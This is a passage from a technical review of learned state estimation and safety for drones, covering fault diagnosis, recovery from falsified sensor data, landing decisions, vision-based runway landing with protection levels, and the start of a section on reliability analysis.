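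At Orlando, a better estimator would only have helped each drone follow the wrong path more accurately. The innovations would have looked normal, and a conformal region around each drone's forecast would not have revealed that the show was in the wrong place. A check before take-off could have revealed it by comparing each drone's measured position on the launch grid with the starting point of its assigned path. A 5 m offset is large compared with the 0.8 m error typical of a satellite receiver, and a similar offset across 500 drones would be unlikely to come from noise. A second check could compare the version of the flight-path file on every drone and keep the motors off until all of them match. This would catch a missing update, but not a wrong centre that every drone had received.

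Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at every show, independent verification of each show's parameters, signed checklists, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show.

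## Learned fault diagnosis and recovery

Checks before take-off can't catch a rotor or sensor that fails in mid-air. The flight software must then determine whether something is wrong, which component is at fault, and how to respond. A mistake in any of these steps can bring down a drone that could still fly, as happened with Amazon's MK30 when its software wrongly registered a landing.

### Why different faults look alike

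Flight software usually detects a fault from a residual, the difference between the measured motion and the motion that a model predicts. If a hovering drone with eight rotors loses one, it loses an eighth of its lift and accelerates downward at 1.2 m/s². A downward gust can produce the same vertical residual, and so can an accelerometer with an offset of 1.2 m/s², although in that case the drone isn't falling.

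| Cause | Torque on the drone | Residual when the motor commands increase | Separate height sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rotor | Fixed pattern that depends on the rotor's position | Grows in proportion | Confirms the fall |
| Downward gust | Varies, often small | Changes little | Confirms the fall |
| Accelerometer offset | None at first | Changes little | Contradicts the fall |

Faults in different sensors are harder to tell apart once the controller reacts, because a false reading then causes real motion. In *Flight Recovery of MAVs with Compromised IMU*, Tu, Fei and colleagues (2019) simulated a small quadcopter with either false position or false gyroscope readings, and adjusted the errors until the two flights looked alike. The residuals from their hand-designed estimator were also nearly the same, so the residuals couldn't be used to identify the faulty sensor.

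The researchers then compared the readings with the drone's known mass and moments of inertia, which determine how quickly a given torque turns it. When the position was false, the drone actually tilted, and its rotation matched the torque from the motors. The false gyroscope readings described a rotation that the motors' torque could not have produced. They made a signal that tracks errors in the assumed inertia fluctuate far beyond its normal range, which identified the gyroscope as the source of the false readings.

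A neural network can learn from examples to recognize faults in sensor readings. Sadhu, Zonouz and Pompili (2020), in *On-board Deep-learning-based Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Fault Cause Detection and Identification*, trained one network to detect unusual IMU readings and another to classify their cause. The classifier was about 99% accurate in simulation but at most 88% accurate on a real 37-gram drone. De Alvear Cárdenas and de Visser (2024), in *Unreal Success*, added a camera, which shows the drone's motion independently of the IMU. Their network distinguished a healthy drone from 16 combinations of damaged propeller and severity with 98.86% accuracy, but only in simulation.

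Neither result shows that a network can distinguish a fault from an attack on a real drone. Sadhu and colleagues discuss attacks as a motivation, but all nine classes in their real-drone test were propeller failures. Tu and colleagues use the same recovery for faults and attacks, so the distinction matters less for stabilising the drone than for deciding what to do afterwards, when an attacker may interfere with another sensor or be waiting where the drone lands.

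### Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance

Caltech's Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance (NFFT) detects a failed motor, identifies it and redistributes its work among the others. It builds on an earlier controller for flight in wind, described in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022). In that controller, a network pre-trained on flight data outputs a small set of patterns for the aerodynamic forces on the drone. The network stays fixed in flight, and the software adjusts only the weight of each pattern.

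O'Connell, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, added loss of thrust as a second explanation for unexpected motion:

residual ≈ B·(η − 1)·u + φ·a

Here u contains the motor commands, and B converts them into forces and torques. The effectiveness η of each motor runs from 0 for a complete failure to 1 for a healthy motor. The network's patterns are φ, and a contains their weights. The method works as follows:

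1. Before the flight, the network learns φ from ten minutes of manual flying that include no motor failures.
2. In flight, the software compares the measured residual with this formula 50 times a second. It updates a with a rule similar to a Kalman filter's.
3. It finds the values of η that best explain recent residuals, with a penalty of γ·Σ|η − 1| for departing from healthy motors.
4. It treats a motor with very low effectiveness as dead and one with high effectiveness as healthy.
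5. It recalculates how to share the work among the motors, up to ten times a second, so that the drone keeps as much control as possible over thrust, roll, pitch and yaw.

The penalty in step 3 uses absolute values because a motor failure usually affects one motor. With squares, the penalty would be 1 for one dead motor but only 0.5 for two motors at half power, so the software would tend to attribute the loss to several motors. With absolute values, it is 1 in both cases. If γ is too small, ordinary modelling errors look like weak motors, and if it is very large, the software never adapts.

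The software also keeps sending the failed motor its normal command. If the command were zero, a failed motor and a healthy one would both produce no thrust, so the residual would no longer distinguish them.

O'Connell and colleagues tested NFFT by using software to switch off one motor of a 9.4 kg, eight-rotor drone flying at 7.5 m/s. The table gives the results for an outer motor, where a failure disturbs the drone most. The angles are peak errors averaged over four failures.

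| Controller | Roll error | Pitch error | Yaw error | Average position error compared with ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot's standard controller | 8.4° | 8.1° | 12.9° | – |
| Neural-Fly alone | 9.9° | 9.5° | 15.7° | 74% higher |
| NFFT | 7.5° | 7.4° | 7.0° | 48% lower |
| NFFT's reallocation, with the failure known at once | 3.6° | 3.4° | 1.9° | Similar to NFFT |

NFFT converged on a new division of work among the motors in 0.66 seconds. Neural-Fly alone did worse than the standard controller because it treated the lost thrust as an aerodynamic force and kept relying on the dead motor. Estimating η without the network worked reasonably well in hover, but in forward flight the software attributed aerodynamic forces to weak motors. Diagnosis therefore required a model of both aerodynamic forces and motor faults, although the network's training data included no motor failures.

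The last row shows that the peak angles were less than half as large when the failure was known immediately instead of inferred. The drone's motors already reported telemetry, which the researchers used to check NFFT's estimates. Soon-Jo Chung, who leads the group, argues in Caltech's announcement of the method, *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail*, that a full set of rotor sensors would be heavy and expensive, and could itself fail. Each rotor might need separate sensors for its structure, motor and wiring. This is a good reason to use NFFT as a backup, but a weaker reason to ignore motor telemetry that a drone already has.

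Four failures per motor position on one aircraft are too few to establish reliability, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. An aircraft with eight rotors still has plenty of spare thrust after losing one, whereas a quadcopter has to give up control of its heading and let itself spin.

Later work from Caltech adapts part of the network in flight. In *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) train a network on simulated faults to correct an ordinary controller. To choose which layer to adapt, they add small random changes to one layer at a time and simulate faults that were not in the training data. The software then updates only the layer whose changes reduced the tracking error most, or increased it least. This takes less computation than updating the whole network, and the researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the tracking error stays bounded.

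The method assumes that every actuator keeps some effectiveness, so it does not cover the dead motors in the NFFT flights. The case study is a spacecraft with four reaction wheels, so it is not yet evidence about drones. The choice of layer is also debatable, because the test averages the effects of small random changes. The effects of changes in opposite directions largely cancel, so the test may miss a layer that would help a great deal if the software changed it in the right direction.

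### When the diagnosis relies on a false reading

According to Caltech, NFFT uses only the aircraft's attitude and position over time. The test drone got these from IMUs, barometers, magnetometers and a high-precision GNSS receiver. None of the reported flights included a false position, but its likely effect can be inferred from the equations.

A steadily drifting false position would produce almost no residual, so NFFT would correctly report that all the motors were healthy while the drone flew off course. If the false position accelerated and the estimator accepted it, a residual could appear without the torque that a failed motor causes. The software would probably treat it as an aerodynamic force and compensate for wind that didn't exist. False gyroscope readings could do more harm, because they can imitate the torque pattern of a failed motor and lead the software to shift load away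 from a healthy one.

Atmaca, de Visser and van Kampen address such combined failures with a hand-designed system. A two-stage Kalman filter identifies IMU faults, and a separate algorithm updates the model of the aircraft to account for damaged actuators. They tested the system in simulation, including in turbulence.

Tu and colleagues faced the reverse of NFFT's problem, because they needed to recover from a false IMU using position. A spare IMU may not help, since similar IMUs share the same physical weaknesses and can suffer a common-cause failure. Their method uses the fact that a multirotor's thrust points straight up from its rotors:

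1. The software calculates the drone's acceleration from successive positions.
2. It removes the effect of gravity, which leaves the direction of the thrust.
3. That direction and the compass heading give roll and pitch.

A drone that accelerates horizontally at 1.7 m/s² without climbing must be tilted by about 10 degrees. In a real flight with corrupted IMU readings, the drone crashed in about 0.2 seconds without this method but kept hovering with it, although its position slowly drifted.

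A motion-capture system measured the drone's position 50 times a second, more accurately than ordinary GPS would. At that rate, when acceleration is calculated from three successive positions, independent errors of 1 mm in each cause an acceleration error of about 6 m/s². The software therefore has to smooth the data, which adds delay. The flight shows that the geometry works, but an outdoor drone with an ordinary satellite receiver would have much poorer data. If its position were false, the method would also calculate a false attitude.

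### Replacing a sensor with a prediction

The attitude that Tu and colleagues calculated is a virtual sensor, a prediction that replaces a reading the software has flagged as unreliable. *Learning-based Air Data System for Safe and Efficient Control* (Choromanski, Sindhwani and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network to replace the Pitot tube, a small tube that measures airspeed from air pressure and which rain, ice or dust can block. Winged drones need this measurement because lift depends on airspeed, and GPS gives only speed over the ground.

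The network receives half a second of data, with 50 samples of 22 quantities, including attitude, rotation, acceleration, GPS velocity and the commands to the motors and control surfaces. It learns to predict the Pitot tube's reading. A conventional EKF estimates position, velocity and attitude before the network runs, so a wrong airspeed cannot corrupt those estimates, although a wrong velocity or attitude can still corrupt the airspeed.

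When Choromanski and colleagues trained and tested on real flights, the average prediction error was 2.25 m/s, and in eight further real-flight tests it ranged from 0.8 to 6.0 m/s. These results are less favourable than their claim that the predictions were within 2 m/s for nearly all of the flight time. If a drone tries to fly at 20 m/s with an estimate that is 2.25 m/s too high, it flies at 17.75 m/s and gets 21% less lift at the same wing angle. With an estimate 6 m/s too high, it would lose about half its lift, enough to risk a stall.

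Adding simulated flights to the training data halved the mean squared error on real flights, but the average error fell only slightly, to 2.17 m/s. The network also needed retraining once its output controlled the aircraft, because its errors led the aircraft into situations that were rare in the original data. Retraining it with Pitot readings from such flights added to the original data made its predictions more accurate on five new missions. With the Pitot tube disconnected from the controls, the aircraft closely followed its normal path through sharp turns in gusts of 8 m/s, but at least some of these tests were simulated.

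A virtual sensor's accuracy depends on the readings it still receives. PID-Piper, a recovery system from 2021, uses a learned model to calculate safe motor commands when a sensor's readings are falsified. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which PID-Piper completed every mission with one type of sensor falsified, but only 20% with two types and none with three or more.

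### Isolating every sensor or only the false one

Software that detects false data without identifying their source can ignore all sensors and use a model to predict the drone's motion from the last trusted state. Dash and colleagues tested a 2021 method of this kind on a real drone whose GPS and accelerometer readings were false for 25 seconds during take-off. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 m. Without sensor feedback, the predicted altitude stayed below 10 m after the drone had reached that height, so the controller kept applying thrust and the drone climbed to 18 m. When the researchers repeated the false readings during landing, the drone took about 20 seconds longer to land and came down 15 m from its destination.

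A very small modelling error could cause such an overshoot. A constant error of 0.026 m/s² in vertical acceleration, about a quarter of one percent of gravity, produces an altitude error of 8 m after 25 seconds. Changes in battery voltage or air density can easily alter thrust by more than that. The drone's barometer was still working and could have corrected the error, but the software had isolated it too.

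The researchers' alternative, DeLorean, isolates only the sensors that it diagnoses as false:

1. During normal flight, it stores recent states in windows of about 15 to 18 seconds. When a separate detector raises an alarm, it discards the current window and keeps the previous one.
2. It checks whether successive values of each quantity, such as position or rotation rate, have changed by more than they do in normal flight. It repeats the check over four time steps to ignore brief disturbances.
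3. It links each abnormal quantity to a sensor and isolates that sensor.
4. It predicts the missing quantities from the stored states with a model fitted to flight data, and takes the rest from the working sensors.

DeLorean uses no neural network for diagnosis, although the detector in these tests came from PID-Piper. In a similar flight, the same drone deviated by at most 1.5 m during take-off and landed at its destination. The table shows the results in simulation, where a mission counted as successful only if it ended within 10 m of its destination.

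| Types of sensor falsified | Success, all isolated | Delay, all isolated | Success, DeLorean | Delay, DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 14.5% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 84% | 14.7% | 100% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 84% | 14.5% | 100% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 82% | 12.4% | 88% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 82% | 12.6% | 82% | 12.6% |

DeLorean flew more accurately and lost less time, but both methods crashed equally often. Neither crashed with up to three types of sensor falsified, and each crashed in 4% of missions with four or five. However, the researchers assumed there were no obstacles. An unplanned climb of 8 m beside a building or under a bridge could cause a crash, so DeLorean may be safer than the other method despite their equal crash rates.

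The benefit of using the unaffected sensors also varies between studies. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that descends because its satellite-derived altitude reading is too high. The recovery method replaces the false reading with a prediction from a physical model and returns the drone to a safe height. Combining the prediction with data from the unaffected sensors worked only slightly better than using the prediction alone. This may be because the recovery was short, leaving the prediction little time to drift.

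Selective isolation depends on a correct diagnosis, because a false sensor left in use continues to corrupt the estimate. Isolating every sensor avoids this danger. In simulation, DeLorean identified the false sensors correctly in every test with one or two sensor types affected and in 90% of tests with three or four. A slow drift is a harder case because it changes the position by only centimetres per step, which the check in step 2 would not flag by itself. Dash and colleagues still report that every mission with slowly growing false data succeeded.

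Wind can also trigger a needless recovery. In 20 simulated flights without false data, diagnosis reduced needless recoveries from 15% of flights to 5%, or one flight. The tests on three real drones and a ground vehicle are more encouraging, with no crashes and an average success rate of 92.5%. In all of these tests, software added the false data to the sensor readings, so the results don't show how a real sensor behaves under interference.

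### When to land

Once the software has a probability p that a serious fault exists, it can compare the expected costs of continuing and landing. Suppose that continuing with a real fault costs 100, an unnecessary landing costs 5, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. Continuing then has an expected cost of 100p, and landing has an expected cost of 5(1 − p). Landing is cheaper when

p > 5/(5 + 100) = 4.8%

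The drone should therefore land even when it is much more likely to be healthy than faulty. A 50% threshold would be right only if landing a healthy drone were as harmful as continuing to fly a faulty one. DeLorean uses a 50% threshold to decide whether a sensor is bad, which implies that isolating a good sensor is as harmful as keeping a bad one. If a drone used that threshold for landing, it would keep flying at a fault probability of 40%, with an expected loss of 40, compared with 3 for landing.

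A miscalibrated probability can reverse the decision:

| Stated probability | True probability | Decision | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | Continue, correctly | 3 | 4.9 |
| 3% | 10% | Continue, wrongly | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10% | Land, correctly | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 2% | Land, wrongly | 2 | 4.9 |

A classifier can have high accuracy and still make these mistakes, because accuracy measures only whether the most likely class was correct. A common cause is training data that contains far more faults than real flights do. Suppose half the training examples are faulty, but in service only one decision in 1,000 involves a fault. Even if the network is perfectly calibrated on the training mix, an output of 90% corresponds to a true fault probability of about 0.9%, and the drone should continue. Engineers can correct for this if they know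 the real fault rate. Base rates matter for spoofing alarms for the same reason.

The rule also assumes that landing makes a real fault harmless, which is false if the drone needs the faulty sensor to land, as on Ingenuity's final flight. If the loss from landing with the fault is 60, the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 100 − 60), or 11%. If the loss is 100 or more, landing is never the better choice, and the drone should first stabilise itself or switch to another sensor. Landing in a crowd or within an attacker's reach can be just as harmful.

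Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues point out that existing recovery methods need safe destinations chosen before the flight. They propose having a language model choose one from the drone's camera images, for example an empty roof instead of a crowded one. A separate program would check that the choice is safe and reachable. They have not yet tested this part of the system.

To check calibration, engineers can group past decisions by their stated probability and count how many involved a real fault. Among 100 decisions with a stated probability of 3%, about three should have involved one. If ten did, the drone has been flying on when it should have landed. Real faults are rare, so collecting enough cases takes a lot of flying. Simulation can supply more, but Sadhu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 99% in simulation to 88% on a real drone, so probabilities calibrated in simulation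 may also be wrong in flight.

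## Vision-based landing with a bound on position error

A drone also needs a bound on its position error when landing, because an error that is harmless in cruise can put it beside the runway. Civil aviation uses a protection level, a bound that the error should almost never exceed. Satellite receivers compute it with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which checks redundant signals against one another and calculates how large an undetected error could be. Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus have adapted RAIM to a neural network that locates a runway in a camera image. A camera needs neither ground transmitters nor satellite signals, so it could still guide a landing when satellite navigation is jammed.

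### From runway image to aircraft position

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose only learned component is the network that finds the corners of the runway. Engineers designed the rest by hand.

1. The software cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels containing the runway out of the camera image, shrinking the image first if the runway is too large to fit.
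2. For each of the four corners, the network assigns a probability to every cell of a coarse grid. The average of the cell positions, weighted by these probabilities, is the corner's location, which can fall between two pixels.
3. The network also states a standard deviation for the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each corner. It learns these with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, like the inertial networks described earlier.
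4. Perspective-n-point (PnP), the calculation that the racing drones use, converts the corner locations into the aircraft's position and attitude. Corners with a large stated uncertainty count for less.
5. A consistency test rejects the result if the corners don't fit the shape of the runway.

The average corner error on validation images ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 pixels across the three standard networks the researchers started from. Versions that output the coordinates directly, without the grid, had errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels. The stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

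Valentin and colleagues trained the networks on 10,093 images and validated them on 1,261, all from a public dataset called LARD. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) generated the 14,433 training images in *LARD* with Google Earth Studio. The images show 32 runways at 16 airports, in clear daylight with nothing blocking the view. Valentin and colleagues split these images at random. Because there are about 450 images of each runway, most of the validation images probably showed runways the network had already seen. They also used the known runway location to cut out each square, so a failure to find the runway could not affect the results. The sub-pixel accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the networks would be at an unfamiliar airport or in bad weather, and Valentin and colleagues call for further tests on real images.

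The geometry also converts uncertainty in pixels into uncertainty in position. If H describes how each pixel coordinate changes with the aircraft's position and attitude, and Σ is the covariance of the corner coordinates, the covariance of the estimated position and attitude is (Hᵀ·Σ⁻¹·H)⁻¹. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compared this formula with two random-sampling methods. The formula was about 100 times faster and usually well calibrated, but it was overconfident in some scenarios. It treats the geometry as linear near the estimate and the errors as Gaussian.

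### Checking the corners against one another

Four corners provide eight coordinates, while position and attitude have six unknowns. The two surplus coordinates make the consistency test possible. The software projects the known corners back into the image from the estimated position and attitude, and calculates the difference r between each projected coordinate and the network's. The residual statistic is

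T = Σ (rᵢ/σᵢ)²

where σᵢ is the stated standard deviation of each coordinate. If the errors match the stated uncertainties, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. Its average is then 2, and it exceeds 23 only once in 100,000 images. The software rejects the image when T is above a threshold of this kind. Unlike an innovation gate, this test uses only the current image and the runway's known shape, so earlier errors can't affect it.

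Valentin and colleagues illustrate the test with a common failure in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No position and attitude could produce that view, so T was large. When they introduced the same error into every validation case, T was clearly separated from its normal values, but they show this only in a plot and give no detection rate. The result shows that the test catches one kind of gross error. They didn't try smaller displacements, so it doesn't show how small an error the test can catch.

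The test also depends on calibration. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than stated, T is 44% larger on average. A threshold of 23 then causes about 34 false alarms in 100,000 images instead of one. At 30 images a second, if errors are independent, that is a false alarm every 100 seconds instead of every 56 minutes.

Overstated uncertainty has the opposite effect, because it shrinks T and lets more faults through. Valentin and colleagues say this too, but they also recommend slight underconfidence to keep the test sensitive, which contradicts their formula. A better argument for underconfidence is that it enlarges the protection level.

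### How to compute a protection level from an image

A test that rejects bad images doesn't bound the error in position estimates from the images it accepts. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, August 2026) adds that bound, called the protection level. In aviation, the alert limit is the largest error an operation can tolerate, and the integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds that limit without triggering an alarm. The aircraft may use the camera's estimate only while the protection level is below the alert limit, and must otherwise rely on other instruments. An overly cautious bound is therefore safe, but it makes the system unavailable more often.

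Some errors leave no trace in T. If the network's errors happen to match the view from another position, the geometry simply reports that position, and every residual is zero. Without further assumptions, the protection level would be infinite. Bruvik and colleagues therefore assume that only some corners can be badly wrong at once, and that the rest have Gaussian errors of the stated size. Their calculation for four corners works as follows:

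1. They set the integrity risk at one in 100,000 and give half of it to ordinary noise and half to undetected faults.
2. For ordinary noise, they multiply the standard deviation of the position by k, which is 4.56 for this risk.
3. They assume that each corner is badly wrong in one image in 10,000, independently of the others. About four images in 10,000 then contain a fault, and the test may miss 1.25% of them without exceeding its half of the risk.
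4. They calculate how large a fault can be before the test would miss it less often than that. The result, λ, is the size of the fault's effect on the residuals, measured in standard deviations. Here it is about 7.
5. For each corner, they find the direction of error that moves the position most for a given effect on the residuals. The ratio between the two is the slope g.
6. The protection level is the largest g·λ plus k times the position's standard deviation.

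As a simpler example, suppose a drone averages three altimeters, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, and uses the same risk and fault rate. The average has a standard deviation of 0.58 m, so the noise part is 2.6 m. The test may miss faults of up to 8.4 m in one altimeter often enough that the protection level must account for them. Such a fault moves the average by a third of its size, so the fault part is 2.8 m. Adding the two parts gives a protection level of 5.4 m.

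Nobody has measured the fault rate, which is assumed to be one in 10,000 per corner. Satellite operators can estimate such rates from years of records, but Bruvik and colleagues note that no comparable data exist for networks that locate points in images. A moderate error in the rate has little effect on λ but a larger effect on the probability that two corners are wrong at once. The four-corner version covers only single faults, because two correct corners provide only four coordinates for six unknowns. At the assumed rate, if faults are independent, two or more corners are wrong in about six images in 100 million, which is negligible. At a rate of 1.3 in 1,000 per corner, these faults alone would account for all of the allowed integrity risk, and the method could give no protection level.

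It is also doubtful that the corner errors are independent, because the 184 m error displaced both far corners together when the network mistook the end of the runway. The test caught that error, but the four-corner protection level doesn't cover double faults in general. If the network misplaced an entire runway end once in 10,000 images, such faults would be ten times as frequent as the total allowed risk, so the test would have to catch at least nine in ten of them.

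### How large the bounds are

Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with a standard deviation of one pixel for each coordinate. They used no real or synthetic images. At 2 km from the runway, the protection level was more than 700 m along the approach and between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically.

The distance to a runway straight ahead is hard to measure from a camera image. At 2 km, flying 10 m closer makes the near end of the runway less than one pixel wider in the simulated camera's image, whereas moving 10 m sideways shifts it by 37 pixels. But turning the aircraft by 0.3 degrees also shifts it by 37 pixels, so the software has to use the far end of the runway to tell sideways movement from rotation. If another instrument supplies the attitude, this ambiguity disappears, and the protection levels at 2 km fall to under 140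 m along the approach, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically.

These smaller figures are calculated as if the supplied attitude were exact. A heading error of 0.04 degrees would shift the sideways position by about 1.7 m at this range, and would usually pass the consistency test. The bound therefore needs a separate allowance for error in the supplied attitude.

Using more points also reduces the protection level. At 1 km, with the attitude estimated from the image, the protection level along the approach fell from over 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20 and under 26 m with 30. Most of the reduction comes from the first few extra points, because four corners leave only two surplus coordinates for finding faults. When the number of points n is large, the noise part of the protection level shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the fault part shrinks a little faster. Both parts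 are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise halves the protection level.

### When the stated uncertainty is too small

A protection level depends on the extreme tail of the error distribution, where a small calibration error has a large effect. For the noise part alone, with a stated standard deviation of 2 m and a risk of one in ten million, the bound is 10.7 m, because a Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with that probability. The table shows how often the error would exceed this bound under different true distributions.

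| True error distribution | Errors inside the stated 95% range | Chance of exceeding 10.7 m | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 2.0 m | 95% | 1 in 10 million | On target |
| Gaussian, 2.2 m | 92.5% | 1.3 in a million | 13 times |
| Gaussian, 2.4 m | 90% | 9 in a million | 90 times |
| Gaussian, 3.0 m | 81% | 4 in 10,000 | Nearly 4,000 times |
| Heavy-tailed, 2.0 m | 95% | 1.4 in 10,000 | 1,400 times |

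The third row corresponds to the 20% shortfall that Valentin and colleagues found in their pixel uncertainties. An ordinary calibration check would show a small defect, with 90% of errors falling inside the 95% range. The last row uses a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has more extreme errors than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. A check of the 95% range would show almost nothing wrong, yet the bound would fail 1,400 times as often as it should.

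Testing the tail of the error distribution directly takes a lot of data. If no error exceeded a bound in 1,261 independent images, that would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 420. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take about 30 million independent images without a failure. Conformal prediction avoids the Gaussian assumption, but at this risk it would need about ten million measured errors for calibration. LARD's images are also far from independent, since hundreds of them show the same runway.

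Bruvik and colleagues accept that operational use would require a measured limit on the fault rate and a validated uncertainty. They plan to estimate the fault rate and test the method on LARD. The test should expose large calibration errors, but the dataset is too small to confirm the probability of rare, large errors. That probability will have to rest partly on an argument about what can go wrong, or on a deliberately enlarged covariance.

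### Adding uncertainty to an existing network

Many networks that locate points in images don't output an uncertainty for each point, and retraining them could change predictions that engineers have already validated. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (July 2026), Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues add uncertainty estimates to YOLO-Pose, a widely used family of fast networks, without changing the predicted locations. They freeze the trained network and add small output layers that learn a covariance for each point from the network's errors. They then use separate data to fit one scale factor for each type of point, such as a particular runway corner. On the smaller of two tested versions of one network, the extra layers increased processing time per image from 20.7 to 23.9 milliseconds.

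The shape of the distribution mattered in their tests on photographs of people. They measured the average gap between the stated and actual share of errors inside regions of different sizes. For one large network, the gap was 6.0 percentage points with a Gaussian fit and 0.2 with a Student-t fit. The researchers attribute the heavy tails of the error distribution partly to the original training loss, which gives very large errors almost no weight and so does little to correct them.

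The landing work used more than a million real images that Airbus had collected at several airports, by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night. The Gaussian fit was much better than it had been for human poses, probably because runways vary less. The researchers kept the Gaussian because the aircraft's extended Kalman filter uses a Gaussian covariance. But the position covariance was less accurate than the pixel covariance it was calculated from. At long range, small pixel errors have large, nonlinear effects on position, and the calculation assumes perfect camera calibration.

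The network had a more serious problem in fog during a landing at Charlotte, North Carolina, where it failed on several images and its stated covariance did not consistently grow. The inertial network's covariance behaved similarly on the rolling chair. Klushyn and colleagues recommend separate methods for recognising unfamiliar images, and integrity checks on the navigation result. RAIM, one such check, could catch some of these failures because it tests whether the corners fit the runway's shape.

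The researchers also discard points with a large stated uncertainty. This removes some bad corners, but it can disable the consistency test. Three corners give six coordinates for six unknowns, so some pose fits them despite almost any error, and T is close to zero. If another instrument supplies the attitude, only three unknowns remain, which leaves three surplus coordinates for the test. A system that discards points should therefore recompute its protection level, and report that it is unavailable if too few points remain.

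### Errors that agree with one another

The consistency test is weakest against a common-cause failure within a single image, where one cause moves all the points together. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test becomes less effective as the errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can pass undetected.

A wrong camera setting is enough to cause a position error. If the software assumes a focal length 1% too long, an aircraft 2 km from the simulated runway appears about 20 m farther away than it is. Its estimated height also shifts to fit the image, leaving a mismatch of less than a pixel. Adding more points wouldn't solve this, because they are all captured through the same lens.

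Errors in the training labels are another possible cause. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) found that runway corners in an open worldwide database were usually a few metres out. Even coordinates that matched one source of aerial images often didn't match another. If such errors had a consistent direction, a network could learn them, and validation wouldn't reveal them because its labels would contain the same errors.

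Bougacha and colleagues corrected the coordinates separately for each of their five image sources. They took a picture from directly above each runway end, used a network to locate the painted stripes, and calculated the corner positions. They also put different airports in the training and test sets, so the test measures performance on unfamiliar runways. The new dataset has about 110,000 synthetic images but still assumes good weather.

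Errors can also persist from one image to the next, which makes a Kalman filter overconfident, just as overlapping windows do with the inertial networks. Valentin and colleagues (2024) suggest using images far enough apart for the errors to differ, or a filter that models the correlation. The protection level in the 2026 paper applies to a single image, so a filter that combines images needs a separate protection level calculation.

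Bruvik and colleagues' formula can include correlation between errors if engineers know how strong it is. If they don't, the best protection is a sensor whose errors don't have the same cause. A radio altimeter, for example, measures height without using the corners, so it could reveal a wrong height from the camera. The landing system that Klushyn and colleagues describe makes this comparison possible by sending its position to a filter that also receives satellite, inertial and radio-altimeter data.

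### Using the method on small drones

The calculation needs points with known positions, which some small drones already have in view. A racing gate with eight visible corners gives 16 image coordinates to solve for the six unknowns of the drone's position and orientation, so a drone could apply the same test there. An operator can also paint 20 or 30 well-spaced points on a landing pad, far more cheaply than an airport can add markings to a runway.

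The protection level also shrinks in proportion to the scale of the scene. An image depends only on the ratios between distances, so a marked strip 30 m long and half a metre wide, seen from 10 m away, looks like the simulated runway from 1 km. With the same camera and pixel noise, the protection level along the approach would be about 4 m with four points and 0.3 m with 20. However, the simulated camera has a narrow view and 12 million pixels. Both figures would be four times as large for a wide-angle camera whose focal length in pixels is a quarter as long.

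Short range also makes it easier to use an attitude from the IMU. An attitude error of one degree, plausible for a cheap sensor, corresponds to a position error of 35 m at 2 km but only 17 cm at 10 m. But vibration and motion blur can shift every point in a small drone's image together, and some of the points may leave the camera's view just before touchdown.

Operators would have to measure the fault rate again for each network, camera and type of pad. A delivery fleet could do this faster than an airline because its drones land so often at the same bases. About 30,000 fault-free readings of a point, each from a separate landing, would support a fault rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, if the fleet had an independent record of the true position.

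The runway method can't provide a protection level for a drone landing in an unfamiliar garden, because the drone has no surveyed points and therefore no surplus information to test.

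## Reliability engineering and certification of learned estimators

To approve a drone, an authority needs a failure rate for the whole aircraft, such as how often it will crash or leave its permitted area. Reliability engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of the drone's parts and the ways those parts can fail together. Both are hard to measure for learned estimators, and a mistake about joint failures can change the calculated rate by a factor of hundreds.

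### From a wrong estimate to a failed flight

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. For each function, they work out what happens if its output is missing, late or wrong, and how serious that would be in each phase of flight. A false position often ranks as more serious than a missing one, as the comparison of spoofing with jamming showed.

Engineers draw a fault tree with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and their probabilities roughly add if the events are rare. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply only if the causes are independent.

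Suppose a drone on a one-hour flight has two position sources, a satellite receiver and a neural network that matches camera images to a map. Each gives a false position on one flight in 10,000. If only one is wrong, the two disagree, and the software follows the wrong one in one case out of 100. The flight computer fails once in a million flights. The table shows how often each kind of failure leads the drone out of its permitted area, first if the sources fail independently, then if they share 5% of their failures, meaning that one cause makes both wrong in the same way.

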